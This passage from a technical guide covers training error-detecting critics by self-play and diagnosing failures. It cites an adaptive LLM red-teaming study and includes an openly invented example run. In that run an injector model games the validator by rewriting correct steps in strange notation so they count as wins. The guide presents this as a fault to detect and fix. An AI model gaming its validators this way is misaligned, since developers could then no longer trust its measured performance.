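A detector can learn to catch more faults without raising many more false alarms. Over three rounds of self-play, Yang and colleagues' detector went from catching 63.1% to 72.4% of faulty responses, while its precision, the share of its flags that were right, fell only from 79.6% to 77.2%. On question answering alone, precision fell more, from 72.0% to 66.7%.

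### When a training measure reaches its ceiling

A measure can stop being informative during a run, as a follow-up study of red-teaming shows. In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) trained a defender on pairs of responses, one better than the other. After each update, Tava measured the share of the last 20 training pairs for which the defender favored the better response more strongly than the original model did. This share was 100% in every round from the eighth to the twelfth and last, yet 57–65% of the attacker's new attacks still succeeded over the final four rounds.

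The measure covered only examples the defender had just trained on, and even a tiny shift in the right direction counted as a success. Once it reached 100%, it couldn't show whether the defender had memorized those pairs or could resist new attacks. A critic's accuracy on stored contests could mislead a developer in the same way.

Two other measures in the study had a similar problem. By the end, at least one attack in eight succeeded on every test task in all three versions of the experiment, although the share of individual attacks that succeeded ranged from 53% to 84%. To measure variety, Tava compared the three-word phrases in different attacks. These overlapped so little from the start that the measure barely changed, even though 83–88% of the attacks in the main run eventually began with the same four words. The average distance between embeddings did reflect the narrowing, falling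 to 55% of its original value, though partly because the attacks got longer. Each version ran only once, but the problem with the measures doesn't depend on how typical the runs were.

The equivalent for a critic would be to count an error as caught if any of eight critiques finds it. The critic may score 100% on that measure even when most individual critiques miss the error. The detection rate per critique on newly inserted errors leaves more room to show a change.

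### From symptom to remedy

Several problems can produce the same win rate, so it makes sense to confirm the cause before changing the game:

| Symptom | Likely cause | Confirming test | First remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injector rarely wins, and most groups are silent | Critic is too strong | Run the injector against older critics | Give the injector some contests against older critics |
| Win rate near 50%, but many silent groups | Errors are either trivial or impossible | Give the never-caught errors to a stronger critic | Reward errors of intermediate difficulty |
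| Detection and false alarm rates rise together | Critic is flagging more | Compare how often it flags altered steps and their originals | Add correct work to the critic's training |
| Win rate jumps, but accuracy on natural errors doesn't change | Injector is exploiting the validator | Read 50 injector wins | Fix the validator and discard the affected data |
| Win rate is steady while one type of error takes over | Injector has found a narrow trick | Track type shares and embedding distances | Reward variety |
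| Errors from old injectors start to succeed again | Critic is forgetting | Run the new critic on saved errors | Replay those errors |
| Critic catches valid inserted errors but misses natural ones | Inserted errors have become unrealistic | Test natural errors from several sources | Mix natural errors into training |
| Training measure is at its maximum, but new errors still succeed | Measure has reached its ceiling | Test on newly inserted errors | Replace the measure |
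| Win rate moves by a few points | Possibly chance | Repeat the check with more errors | Leave the settings alone |

### An invented run, checked four times

The following run is invented, but its numbers are consistent with the formulas above. A developer trains a critic of mathematical solutions and checks it every 200 training steps. Each check uses 200 newly inserted errors that passed the validator, plus a fixed set of 500 natural errors and 500 correct steps. The developer reads up to 50 of the injector's wins.

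| | Check 1 | Check 2 | Check 3 | Check 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injector wins in 200 contests | 12 (6%) | 30 (15%) | 92 (46%) | 66 (33%) |
| 95% interval | 3.5–10.2% | 10.7–20.6% | 39.2–52.9% | 26.9–39.8% |
| Mixed groups, G = 8 | 21% | 43% | 64% | 75% |
| Invalid wins among those read | 1 of 12 | 3 of 30 | 34 of 50 | 4 of 50 |
| Natural errors caught | 61% | 63% | 66% | 71% |
| Natural correct steps flagged | 20% | 20% | 28% | 19% |
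| Detection minus false alarms, natural work | 41 | 43 | 38 | 52 |

At the first check, the critic dominates. The injector wins 6% of contests, and 79% of the critic's groups are silent. Nearly all of the injector's wins involve real errors, so the validator seems sound. The injector does better against older critics, so the developer has it face them in half of its contests.

By the second check, the correction has started to work. The win rate has risen by nine points, with an interval of roughly 3 to 15, and twice as many groups carry a signal. Accuracy on natural errors has changed by only two points, which could easily be chance. The developer continues the run without changes.

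The third check's results misleadingly suggest a full recovery, with a win rate close to 50% and almost two-thirds of groups mixed. In 34 of the 50 injector wins that the developer reads, the change is harmless. The injector has learned to rewrite correct steps in such strange notation that the validator's solver can't continue from them. Many of the mixed groups also come from the critic flagging harmless changes by chance.

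To estimate the real win rate, the developer also reads 50 of the 108 changes that the critic flagged and finds three more harmless ones. At that rate, about six of the 108 are harmless. Adding the 63 harmless changes that count as injector wins gives about 69 harmless changes out of 200. The critic has therefore missed about 29 of 131 real errors, or 22%.

On natural work, the critic now flags 28% of correct steps, up from 20%, a larger change than chance would normally produce. Training on the harmless changes is teaching it to flag correct work. A pacing controller that tracked only the detection rate could make this worse by giving the critic extra training on the same data.

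The developer restores both models to the versions saved at the second check and discards every contest since then. A change now counts as an error only if it defeats a second solver, from a different model family. Before restarting, the developer tests the new validator on the 34 harmless changes, and the validator rejects 31.

At the fourth check, the injector wins only 33% of contests, but this recovery is real because only four of its 50 wins are invalid. The critic catches more natural errors than at any earlier check, and its false alarm rate is back to 19%. The difference between its catch rate and its false alarm rate on natural work has grown by 11 points since the first check, with an interval of about 3 to 19.

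Cross-play shows that both players have improved. The newest injector wins 48% of contests against the critic from the second check, while the injector from that check won only 15%. The newest critic shows no sign of forgetting, since it catches 192 of the 200 errors saved from the first check and 178 of the 200 from the second, compared with 188 and 170 for the critics that originally faced them.

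The fixed set of natural errors has already guided several decisions, so the developer finally tests the first and last critics on another, unused set. The first critic catches 60% of the errors and flags 21% of the correct steps, while the last catches 69% and flags 20%. The difference between the two rates rises from 39 to 49 points, a gain of ten points.
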